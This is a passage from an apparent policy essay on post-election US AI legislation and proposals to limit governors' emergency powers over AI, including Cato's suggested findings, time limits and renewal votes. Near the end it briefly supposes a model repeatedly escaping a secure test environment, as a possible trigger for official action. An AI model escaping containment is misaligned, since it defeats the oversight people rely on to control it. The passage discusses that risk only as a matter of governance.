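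*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and seem eager to act on AI. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Trump opposes measures that could slow the industry, so any of these bills may fail.

### Limits on emergency powers

Sanders has also called for treating AI development as a national emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that many state emergency laws define a disaster broadly enough to include AI and let governors suspend rules and take over private property. Several states limited such powers only after governors had used them during the Covid-19 pandemic.

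Cato would let governors act immediately in an emergency, but only after objective findings, such as an independent technical body's conclusion that AI had disrupted the power grid. A declaration would lapse within about 14 days unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would also specify in advance which powers apply to AI.

These limits would remove much of the danger in the third mark of extraordinary action. But a finding that requires actual damage could come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible. Legislatures could also let an independent body act on test results, such as a model repeatedly escaping a secure test environment. Choosing those tests before a crisis would meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of extraordinary action say where they would draw the line.
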